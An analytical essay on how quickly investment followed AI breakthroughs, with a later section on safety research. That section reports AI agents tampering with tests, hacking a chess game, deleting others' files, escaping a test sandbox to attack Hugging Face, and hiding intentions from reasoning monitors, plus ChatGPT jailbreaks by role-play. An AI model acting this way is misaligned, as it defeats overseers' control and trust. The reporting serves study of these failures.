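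Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that even the charts are weak evidence, because they have few data points and better algorithms can change the slope. In one set of experiments, though at much smaller scale, an improved recipe gained accuracy more than twice as fast as the algorithm DeepSeek had used. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was so cheap.

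Both sides agree that much of the benefit comes from letting models think longer. Ord regards this as a lasting expense because the developer pays it with every use. Epoch AI answers that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling five- to tenfold a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December.

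Longer thinking has also become more useful. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that o1 and R1 probably stopped benefiting from more thinking once they reached the longest lengths they had used in training, while some newer models keep improving far beyond that point. If so, a developer could pay for better answers to the most valuable questions without a larger training run. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, reinforcement learning was still speeding up progress there around the time Ord was writing. That doesn't refute Ord, because Anthropic may have had more cheap growth left than OpenAI did.

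Companies that already have money can get the first large gains from a new method very quickly, but later gains may cost more. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on the reinforcement learning stage of training was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions.

### When the money comes first

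The capital lag is negative if someone commits $1 billion before the demonstration. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI came ten months before GPT-3 and helped pay for it. Several newer laboratories have raised at least $1 billion before showing any method that beats existing ones.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It raised $1 billion that September, eight days before o1 appeared, and another $2 billion in April 2025. It had no product and had said almost nothing about its technique. Thinking Machines Lab had also released nothing when it raised its $2 billion in July 2025. Its first product, in October, was a service for adapting existing models, which is useful but isn't a new method.

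Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is a clearer example because it has named the method it is betting on. LeCun left Meta to build world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop instead of which word comes next. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun's group at Meta had published smaller experiments with world models, but none had clearly beaten the leading language models at the work people pay for. If AMI Labs first did so in March 2028, the capital lag for world models would be minus 24 months.

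These investors are relying on reputations. Google and Baidu did something similar when they bid for Hinton's company, but they had already seen AlexNet win. The sums have also grown, and a first investment of $1 billion in a famous researcher is now plausible.

A negative lag is easy to mistake for foresight. The lag is counted from the demonstration that a method works, so it can't be calculated for methods that never do. If investors back ten laboratories and one succeeds, the record will include the breakthrough they funded years in advance but not the nine failures.

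## Why did the lags differ, and are they getting shorter?

Industry took at least three years to commit $1 billion to convolutional networks, seven months for chat assistants, and between 12 and 20 months for reasoning models. RLHF, which came after convolutional networks and before chat assistants, took the longest. The first money arrived as fast in 2012 as it did after ChatGPT. Developers can now raise $1 billion for a new method much sooner than they could in 2013, but there is little evidence that investors have become quicker to recognise a good method.

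### The five cases side by side

All lags are measured from the demonstration. Where the table gives two figures for the first $1 billion, the shorter one includes a deal whose link to the method is looser or less certain.

| Method | Demonstration | First money | First $1 billion | Computing response | Hiring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | October 2012 | 2 months | 37 or 53 months | about 3 years (AlphaGo) | 5 months for professors, 3 to 4 years for job advertisements |
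| Transformer | June 2017 | about 25 months | 25 or 45 months | 35 months (GPT-3) | no separate record |
| RLHF | June 2017 | about 47 months | 67 or 83 months | too small to see | about 40 contractors after nearly 5 years |
| Chat assistants | November 2022 | 2 months | 7 months | 2 to 5 months (chip orders) | about a year |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | 3 months | 12 or 20 months | 7 to 10 months (o3, Grok 4) | 20 months (Meta's 3,000 engineers) |

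One method clearly came before the other in nine of the ten possible pairs; the exception is the transformer and RLHF, whose papers came out in the same month. In seven of the nine, the later method had the shorter lag to $1 billion, using either the shorter or the longer figures. But randomly shuffling the five lags would produce at least seven out of nine one time in six. For the lag to the first money, the later method was faster in four pairs, slower in four and tied in one.

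The hiring records mostly count different things, but job advertisements allow one fair comparison. By that measure, the lag shortened from three or four years after AlexNet to about one year after ChatGPT.

Even a one-in-six chance makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it assumes the cases are independent. Microsoft's 2019 investment paid for the computer that trained GPT-3. ChatGPT used a later model from the same family, and demand for it led companies to buy many of the chips that developers then used to train reasoning models. Each method after 2017 therefore started with more money and equipment than the last, which makes the five lags more like one connected series than five separate tests of investors' judgement.

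### Other start dates, other thresholds

People choose start dates after they know which methods succeeded, and several dates are usually defensible. The next table shows how many months the longer figures for the first $1 billion change when the start date changes. For convolutional networks, the earliest start is the 1998 comparison of digit readers, and for chat assistants it is Google's Meena paper. The latest start is GPT-3 for the transformer and the InstructGPT paper for RLHF.

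| Method | Dates used above | Earliest start | Latest start | Threshold of 1.5% of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 53 | 221 | 53 | 15 |
| Transformer | 45 | 45 | 10 | 67 |
| RLHF | 83 | 83 | 26 | 96 |
| Chat assistants | 7 | 41 | 7 | 10 |
| Reasoning models | 20 | 20 | 20 | none after 27 |

With the earliest dates, the lags get shorter over time, and the later method is faster in all nine pairs. With the latest dates, only convolutional networks still look slow, and the four methods since 2020 show no trend, at 10, 26, 7 and 20 months.

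The trend is perfect partly because four of the five commitments came in 2021 or later, which gives earlier methods longer lags. Suppose investors had ignored AI until 2023 and then funded every promising method at once. A method from 2017 would show a lag of six years and a method from 2022 a lag of one, even though nobody had become better at judging research.

Recent methods also haven't had time to show long lags. If a method demonstrated after January 2020 takes as long as RLHF did to attract its first billion dollars, it hasn't reached that point yet. The table includes reasoning models because their lag was only about a year, but it omits methods from 2024 that haven't yet attracted that much money. Any list drawn up in 2026 would therefore lean towards short lags among its most recent entries.

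The last column of the table replaces the fixed $1 billion threshold with 1.5% of worldwide corporate investment in AI in the year of the deal, using the AI Index totals. That is about $220 million for 2013 and $8.7 billion for 2025. Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 passes even at the lowest reported price. Microsoft's first two investments in OpenAI were each less than 1% of that year's total, so the lag for the transformer ends with the $10 billion deal of January 2023. Inflection's $1.3 billion is also too small, so the lag for chat assistants ends with Amazon's commitment to Anthropic three months later. No investment specific to reasoning training comes close to the threshold.

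By this measure, convolutional networks had the second-shortest lag of the five, and the trend toward shorter lags disappears. The 15-month figure depends on counting DeepMind, which Google bought as a bet on neural networks in general. Without that deal, the lag would be 37 months, measured to Toyota's institute, which is still far shorter than the lag for the transformer or RLHF.

A fixed sum has become much easier to reach. It better indicates whether a developer can afford to build something large, which is what matters most to people worried about the result. A share of the total better indicates how strongly investors reacted, and there is no clear sign that it has become easier to reach since 2014.

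### Methods that are missing from the list

The table includes only methods that eventually attracted industry capital, so the lags don't show how often a method never attracts it. *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2021) describes a similar problem with general purpose technologies, the few inventions, such as electricity, that change many industries. People can usually identify one only after many years, which is too late for a manager who must choose a strategy now.

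*The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how often new technologies get companies' attention. The researchers searched about three million US patents for phrases that had not existed before 1970, then kept those that Wikipedia associates with a new technology. Of the resulting 1,286 technologies, only 276 (21%) came up in at least 100 earnings calls (listed companies' conference calls with investors) between 2002 and 2019.

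The 276 technologies averaged 141,633 US job advertisements each between 2010 and 2019, while those that came up in fewer than ten calls averaged 1,165. All 1,286 had already done well enough to appear in influential patents and Wikipedia. If AI methods are at all similar, most of those that look promising to specialists never attract industry capital, so they have no lag to measure.

Investors who waited before funding capsule networks, for example, were right to do so. Hinton and two colleagues at Google published the design in October 2017, four months after the transformer paper. A capsule is a group of units that records an object's position and angle as well as its presence. Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits and were much better than a convolutional network at separating overlapping digits. Hinton was the most famous researcher in the field, and the design got admiring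 press coverage. But capsules were slow to train and did not overtake convolutional networks on large collections of photographs, and no large investment followed.

Investors can also fund a breakthrough and be disappointed. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules taken from specialists, were convincingly demonstrated around 1980, when the computer maker DEC began using one to check customers' orders and saved millions of dollars a year. Companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, including hundreds of millions of dollars on a Japanese national project. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. By the late 1980s, the market for the special computers that ran them had collapsed. A study written in 1985 would probably have listed expert systems as a breakthrough that capital followed quickly.

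Self-driving cars are a more awkward example because billion-dollar commitments to them mark the end of the lag for convolutional networks. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. The networks could recognise objects as well as their demonstration had suggested, but the business needed much more than object recognition. So a capital lag ends when somebody becomes confident enough to pay, even if that confidence turns out to be misplaced.

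### How long older technologies took

Even RLHF was fairly quick by the standards of older technologies. In *What Next?*, his Turing Award lecture, the Microsoft database researcher Jim Gray (1999) wrote that research ideas in computing typically needed ten years to become products. One of the lecture's charts traces government-funded research in several fields. Many projects led to a product after five or ten years and to a billion-dollar industry after another five or ten. Relational databases took nearly a decade of research to reach the market.

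Gray's figures measure the time from the research to a billion dollars of business, so they aren't directly comparable with capital lags. Convolutional networks were slow by Gray's measure. Cheque readers were on sale within nine years of the 1989 paper, but the first billion-dollar commitments took at least 26 years, longer than anything in Gray's range. The newer methods were much faster. Google announced that its search engine was using a transformer 28 months after the 2017 paper, and OpenAI was selling access to a model trained with RLHF within five years. Surge alone had revenue of more than $1 billion by the seventh year after the RLHF paper.

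That is some evidence that the path from research to business has become shorter, but Gray had already drawn the same conclusion in June 1999. He wrote that the lag was "shortening because of the gold rush", meaning the internet boom, and the dot-com crash began nine months later. Lags look shorter during a boom because money is easy to raise for almost any idea, and the years since 2023 have been another boom.

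Gray was also arguing that governments should pay for long-term university research, and a long gestation period helps explain why companies won't. But a 1991 survey of 76 large American companies by the economist Edwin Mansfield found a similar average of about seven years between a piece of academic research and the first sale of a product that depended on it. That is about the same as RLHF's lag to its first billion dollars and almost twice the transformer's longer figure.

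Technologies take far longer to spread through a whole economy. Atkin et al. (2014) cite another of Mansfield's findings, that half of the major US iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt by-product coke ovens or continuous annealing lines. They also cite a study of 15 major technologies, which found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

*The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the patent study, estimates that jobs involving a new technology take around 50 years to spread fully across the United States. This is an extrapolation, because no technology in the data set has been followed for 50 years. In the 2023 draft, geographic concentration fell by 18.5% in a technology's first decade, and at that steady pace it would take about 54 years to disappear.

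These very long lags mostly concern users. One board can decide to invest, whereas adoption across an economy requires thousands of firms to change how they work. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) finds that skill shortages are severe when firms first adopt a technology and ease as workers adjust. The shortages include management and coordination skills as well as technical expertise. They would help explain why ordinary employers began advertising for AI skills well after the technology companies had started buying.

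### What held the money back

Four things could explain why the lags differed between the AI cases: whether people outside the field could see the result for themselves, whether anyone could sell the improvement, whether the chips and data already existed, and whether investors understood the research. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, and there are only five cases, so no statistical method could separate their effects. Comparing cases that are alike in most respects is more useful.

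Outsiders could try ChatGPT but not Google's chatbots, and only ChatGPT brought in outside money quickly. ChatGPT was also a much better product, so access doesn't fully explain the difference. Public access isn't always necessary, since AlexNet's first bidders were companies whose own AI researchers could judge the result from a paper. Being able to try a product seems to matter mainly to investors without such researchers.

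The transformer and RLHF papers of June 2017 show how much it matters whether a result can be sold. Investors could read both, but only the transformer had an immediate commercial use, and RLHF took years longer to attract its first billion dollars. Investors don't always wait for evidence of sales, though. Inflection raised its $1.3 billion about two months after launching its chatbot.

How fast developers could scale up a method depended most on the chips and data that already existed. Very large training runs took about three years to appear after AlexNet, whereas OpenAI increased its reasoning compute tenfold within seven months of o1, before anyone is known to have discussed spending a billion dollars on reasoning training. Data was more of a constraint than chips, and the first billion-dollar budget reported for reasoning training was for new problems to train models on.

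Investors may also have been slow because they didn't follow the research. Jenny Xiao estimated in 2026 that they trail it by three to five years. Xiao left OpenAI a week after ChatGPT's debut to co-found Leonis Capital, a "research-driven" venture firm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Researcher turned VC on what we’re missing on the AI Bubble* (2026). Leonis benefits if people believe that other investors are behind, but Xiao has also worked in both AI research and investing.

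A lag of three to five years fits both figures for convolutional networks and the longer one for the transformer. It also fits startup investment, since Cohere's $40 million raise came 51 months after the transformer paper. It is too short for RLHF and much too long for ChatGPT and reasoning models.

The estimate better describes how long investors take to act on a paper. Inflection's backers took only seven months to react to ChatGPT, but by then the transformer was six years old. On that view, investors reacted quickly to ChatGPT because they could judge it without reading any research, and they were no faster at acting on papers than before.

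Investors had heard of AI by then. An earlier version of the patent study found that more than 15% of earnings calls in 2019 included an AI term, according to Nicholas Bloom's summary in Stanford HAI's *Tracking the Growth of New Technology Jobs* (2020). Most startup investors still waited until after GPT-3 to back companies building large language models. They could know that AI mattered without knowing which method to fund. Even Microsoft's technology chief, who had far better technical advice than they did, dismissed the leading laboratories until his own engineers struggled to copy BERT.

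The supply of chips and money seems to explain most of the recent speed, and a product that outsiders could try explains why so many new investors arrived in 2023. Better understanding of research is the weakest explanation. If it had improved greatly, the first money would probably have arrived sooner after later breakthroughs than it did in 2012, when it took only two months.

### Does profit bring the money early?

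Several of these delays look like missed chances to profit, which bears on an old dispute about how advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it online that September. Paul Christiano led the first RLHF paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

Christiano argues that if a developer can raise X dollars to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone else could almost certainly have raised half of X to train an AI that would merely transform the economy. That earlier AI would have earned huge profits in the meantime, so investors will pay for the weaker systems first. By the time an AI capable of takeover is possible, its developer will be competing with an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars, and will find it hard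 to get far ahead. Researchers would have powerful but less dangerous systems to study before then.

Yudkowsky replied that half the money may buy something that earns nothing. He compared AI with a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations only about one neutron in 22,000 is left. If each produces 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. A buyer would want only the second pile, even though the two are almost identical. He accepted that, in hindsight, one can nearly always find a slightly worse forerunner, but argued that the forerunner usually isn't what persuades a board to invest $100 million.

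Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would keep weaker systems from earning much. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little if approval takes years. An AI could therefore become extremely dangerous before any earlier version has made much money.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what AlphaGo showed. Yudkowsky saw a sudden jump in ability that expert opinion had not prepared people for. Christiano answered that computer Go had been a small field, in which individual programmers wrote the best programs until a large laboratory took over, and that progress is easy where little has been spent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected far fewer such jumps once AI had trillions in funding.

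None of the five methods was decisive in the sense Christiano and Yudkowsky meant, so the cases can test only the weaker claim that investors fill the gaps before a large advance. Christiano has been much closer to the truth about the amount of money. He put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions. Yudkowsky called that picture, which also had revenues in the trillions, "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By October 2026 five companies had more than $3 trillion in future commitments, though that total includes some items unrelated to AI. Revenue is still far short of trillions.

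Christiano also said that a jump from $100 billion of research spending in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year would have moved him towards Yudkowsky's view. Spending has grown more smoothly. Capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta has risen by roughly 50% to 80% a year since 2023, counting planned spending for 2026.

Reasoning models also fit Christiano's account. DeepSeek matched o1 in a little over four months, when the field was well funded. Far fewer laboratories were trying to match GPT-3 after its release, and it took 23 months for an equally good model to become available for outsiders to download.

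GPT-3 fits Christiano's rule less well. Taken literally, the rule implies that somebody should have trained a version at half the price in late 2019, but the largest earlier model of its kind had only a tenth as many weights. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before most of its rivals saw a reason to build such a model, and they changed their minds because of GPT-3.

Google's chatbots are a harder case for Christiano. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his view with a company that forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had neglected an obvious source of profit for years. Christiano expected AI companies not to make such mistakes. Yet Google kept its chatbots from the public for almost three years, and most companies ignored RLHF for five, even though the method was public and cheap. Google had reasons for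 caution, but its delay still left a large gap, which ChatGPT filled suddenly.

The profits did appear in one of the places where Yudkowsky had said they might, lightly regulated business. He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would bet on something like AI companions or Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Chat assistants and coding tools, which needed no approval, later attracted much of the money. Self-driving cars did need approval, and GM gave up on its robotaxis after eight years.

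When a product is hard to make, competitors can take years to capture even a very large and widely known profit. Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling its chips at a tenfold markup and expected rivals to erode it, but that did not happen over the next few years. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose almost fivefold between late 2022 and early 2024 while buyers queued for its chips, although Google had been making its own AI chips since 2015.

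## What did safety research achieve during the earlier lags?

Researchers usually found a method's main safety problems before it was widely used, but they rarely had a full fix ready in time. Developers mostly adopted the fixes that also improved their products. The oldest of these problems is that tiny changes to a photograph can make a network misread it. This has been public since 2013 and is still unsolved, so a long lead time does not guarantee a solution.

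### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) appeared in December 2013, fourteen months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and showed how easily such networks could be fooled. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, was a co-author. The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make it assign a wrong label of their choice. On AlexNet, the changes averaged about 0.65% of the pixel range, too little for a person to notice, yet they made the network label a whole set of photographs "ostrich".

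The search for altered images that fool a network succeeded on every image tested. Many of these images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need a copy of the target network. Random noise did much less damage. A network still classified about half of handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable, which helps explain why ordinary testing had not revealed the problem.

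A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, so an attacker who shifts each of n inputs by a small amount ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, changes the total by ε × n × the average size of the weights. A photograph can have 150,000 pixel values, so invisible changes to each can add up to a large change in the total. The paper also proposed a defence called adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data with their correct labels. In one test on digits, it cut the error rate on altered images from 89% to 18%.

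Researchers had identified the problem, proposed an explanation and developed a partial defence 11 months before Toyota committed its $1 billion and 27 months before Intel agreed to buy Mobileye.

The defences are still weak. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models, the newest from 2024. In one standard test, models sort small photographs into ten categories, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The best defended model gets 75.28% of the attacked photographs right. Without an attack it gets 93.6% right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on normal photographs. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Among defended models that could be matched with an undefended network of exactly the same design, the defence lowered accuracy without an attack by 7.9 percentage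 points on average.

When attackers could change each pixel of an ImageNet photograph by only 4 levels, 30 defended models averaged 47% accuracy. Real attackers don't have to respect such limits. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even these restricted "toy" problems as largely unsolved.

Bad testing wasted some of the effort. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers later broke more than 50 defences that had appeared at leading conferences. Many attacks work by following the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the error. Some defences only hid the gradient, so standard attacks failed even though the network was no safer. *Auto-ART* (2026) finds that the same cycle of optimistic claims and later failures continues.

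Defending networks against adversarial examples was a very hard problem. It's hard to blame the limited progress on a shortage of time, people or access, because researchers have written thousands of papers on the subject and anyone with a graphics card could train a network to attack. Companies also had little reason to adopt the defences, which made products worse in everyday use to protect them from attacks that few customers had encountered.

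### Five problems from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is the best-known list of safety problems from this period. The six researchers who wrote it, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems that people could already run experiments on. They illustrated each one with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | A case from real products |
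|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | knocks over a vase because that is faster | AI agents delete users' files |
| Reward hacking | covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one | coding agents tamper with the tests |
| Scalable oversight | can't ask the owner about every object it might throw away | IBM's Watson learned cancer care without patient records |
| Safe exploration | tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads |
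| Distributional shift | uses office habits on a factory floor | a Tesla failed to tell a white truck from the sky |

All five have appeared in products, though some of the matches are loose. The clearest evidence for side effects and reward hacking comes from users of AI agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints. About 17% involve destructive actions and 6% reward hacking, and 121 cases are rated severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. They are decent evidence that these failures happen in ordinary use, but not of how often they happen.

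Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looked for three of the problems in older cases. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. In the Tesla crash of May 2016, a month before the list came out, the driver could have braked but was relying too heavily on the automation. In both cases, a safeguard existed and people didn't use it, so more years of technical research might not have helped.

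The Watson case fits the list better. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on the system over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from learning from patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. When the project ended, doctors still did not trust the system enough to use it on patients.

Researchers made uneven progress on remedies. RLHF, which Amodei and Paul Christiano helped publish a year later, was a partial answer to scalable oversight, and chatbot developers adopted it widely. Side effects were harder even to define. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any difference between the present state of the world and its starting state, but the robot would then also have a reason to stop people from changing things. A designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always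 safe, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

They also considered penalising the robot's influence, measured by how much information its actions could transmit to its surroundings. That measure can understate harm, because a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit. No major developer is known to train its agents with an explicit penalty of any of these kinds.

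### Language models before ChatGPT

Researchers had documented most of ChatGPT's faults before it existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for nine months because it feared misuse. In September 2020 Samuel Gehman and colleagues published 100,000 sentence openings for testing language models, and found that even harmless-looking ones could lead GPT-2 and GPT-3 to produce toxic text. That December, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, some containing people's names and phone numbers.

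Researchers also worried early on about models stating falsehoods. In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, so scaling alone was unlikely to fix the problem.

By 2022, AI labs were testing language models for harmful output on a large scale. DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Anthropic published almost 39,000 attempts by people to get harmful answers from its models.

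Research on how the models worked was much less advanced. In December 2021, Chris Olah's group at Anthropic explained in detail how some transformers with at most two layers produced their outputs. It found that pairs of attention heads could find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so nobody could use this work to check a commercial model.

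When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it had two main protections. OpenAI had used RLHF to train it to refuse inappropriate requests, and a separate filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content. OpenAI cautioned that both would make mistakes. Within days, users got around the refusals, for instance by asking the model to play a character. OpenAI did not describe any check on the model's internal workings.

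Testing and RLHF were ready in rough form by the time OpenAI built ChatGPT, and the company used both. They also made the chatbot more pleasant and less embarrassing to sell. Outsiders effectively had less time than the 45 months between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, because they could download a model comparable to GPT-3 for only the last six.

### Cheating by reasoning models

Reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task, is a particular danger in reasoning training. If a model passes a software test by altering the test, the training reinforces the cheating.

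In December 2016, OpenAI published an example in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. The same failure appeared when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI reported that during one security exercise, the target computer failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, started its own copy of the target and had it print the answer.

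Later tests found much more cheating. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. The preview version of o1 tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs, while o3 did so in 88%, in one case by editing the file that stored the board. An impossible goal makes cheating more likely, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

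The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models on everyday tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the full range.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
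| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker averages results over 25 scenarios. In one of them, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which would count as a side effect under the 2016 list. With so few scenarios, the confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

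A low score also may not carry over to other settings. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cheating on its own hacking exercises. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and there was no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried. When a setup error made an exercise impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

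Working in groups can make AI agents more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A developer could therefore catch one agent cheating and still have others that cheat because they saw it.

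Cheating has already caused trouble outside the laboratory. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer.

### Reading the reasoning

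Reasoning models write out their reasoning, which gave safety researchers a new tool. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model check that text for cheating. It caught about 95% of the cheating in their test, compared with about 60% when it could see only the reasoning model's actions. But when they also trained the reasoning model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

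Even without such training, the written reasoning can be incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time.

AISI's more recent results are similar. Models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong in less than half of cases. AISI now combines human review with an automated monitor that examines both reasoning and actions. It expects these methods to become less effective as models improve.

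Another approach makes cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in programming tasks, so that a program can verify whether a model took one. This avoids relying on the judgement of people or other models, but it measures only the use of planted shortcuts.

Researchers noticed reward hacking years before the first reasoning models, and they had a useful way to monitor it within six months of o1. They still have no reliable way to prevent it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year, but that building a grader models couldn't fool still took many attempts.

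### How small the field was

Very few people worked on these problems full-time. In 2013, perhaps a few dozen people were working on the risks of advanced AI, mostly at small institutes. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded about $7 million from a donation by Elon Musk to 37 projects. Companies invested about $25 billion in AI that year, roughly 3,600 times as much. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that around $50 million was spent on preventing the worst outcomes from AI in 2020, compared with total AI investment of $222 billion.

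Stephen McAleese counted about 400 staff at AI safety organisations in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 were technical researchers, and the rest worked on policy and other non-technical questions.

The table's rough spending estimates are based on staff numbers and an assumed cost of $500,000 per person per year, including computing. That figure is probably high for a nonprofit and low for a leading laboratory.

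| Year | Safety staff | Estimated cost | Corporate AI investment | Safety as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | $200 million | $253 billion | 0.08% |
| 2025 | 1,100 | $550 million | $582 billion | 0.09% |

The safety research field almost tripled in three years but grew only slightly faster than investment. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would have about 1,500 people in 2026. At $500,000 each, they would cost $750 million, or about a week of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure.

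These counts are based on a narrow definition of safety. They omit most academics who study adversarial examples, privacy or bias, and many company engineers who build filters. A broader definition would give much higher counts, particularly for the years after AlexNet. The counts are most useful as a measure of research on how advanced systems might cheat, deceive or escape control.

### Was time the limit?

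Safety researchers may mainly have lacked time. They had almost no time to study ChatGPT itself before it was in mass use. AISI warns that faster release cycles may leave outside testers too little time to check their results, and that cheating by models adds to this work. Time also seems to have helped in some cases. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Opus 5.

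The other reading is that researchers had enough time but too few people, too little access to models, or too little influence over developers. Gray Swan's results support this view. Developers have all had the same 27 months since o1, yet the worst model on the list cheats in nearly 80 times as many runs as the best. Google and xAI were not short of money or chips. AISI also concludes that a model's training substantially affects how much it cheats, so developers' choices matter. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in age and size, and cheating rates among Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

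Limited access to models also held research back. Even AISI, a government institute, couldn't see the full reasoning of two OpenAI models in its study. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders may be unable to repeat an experiment. Testing a defence for a large language model also costs far more than attacking a small image network, so fewer researchers can expose bad defences.

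Much of the apparent lead time was also hard to use. Eight years passed between *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and o1, but for most of that time researchers could study reward hacking only in games and simple simulations. They couldn't check whether a model's written reasoning revealed its reward hacking until models could reason well in writing. One more year with a capable model would probably have been more useful than several years without one.

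Incentives best explain which remedies developers adopted. RLHF made chatbots easier to sell, but adversarial training made image recognition less accurate, and Uber's managers had little to gain in the short run from watching their test drivers. Safety commitments have spread since then. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary.

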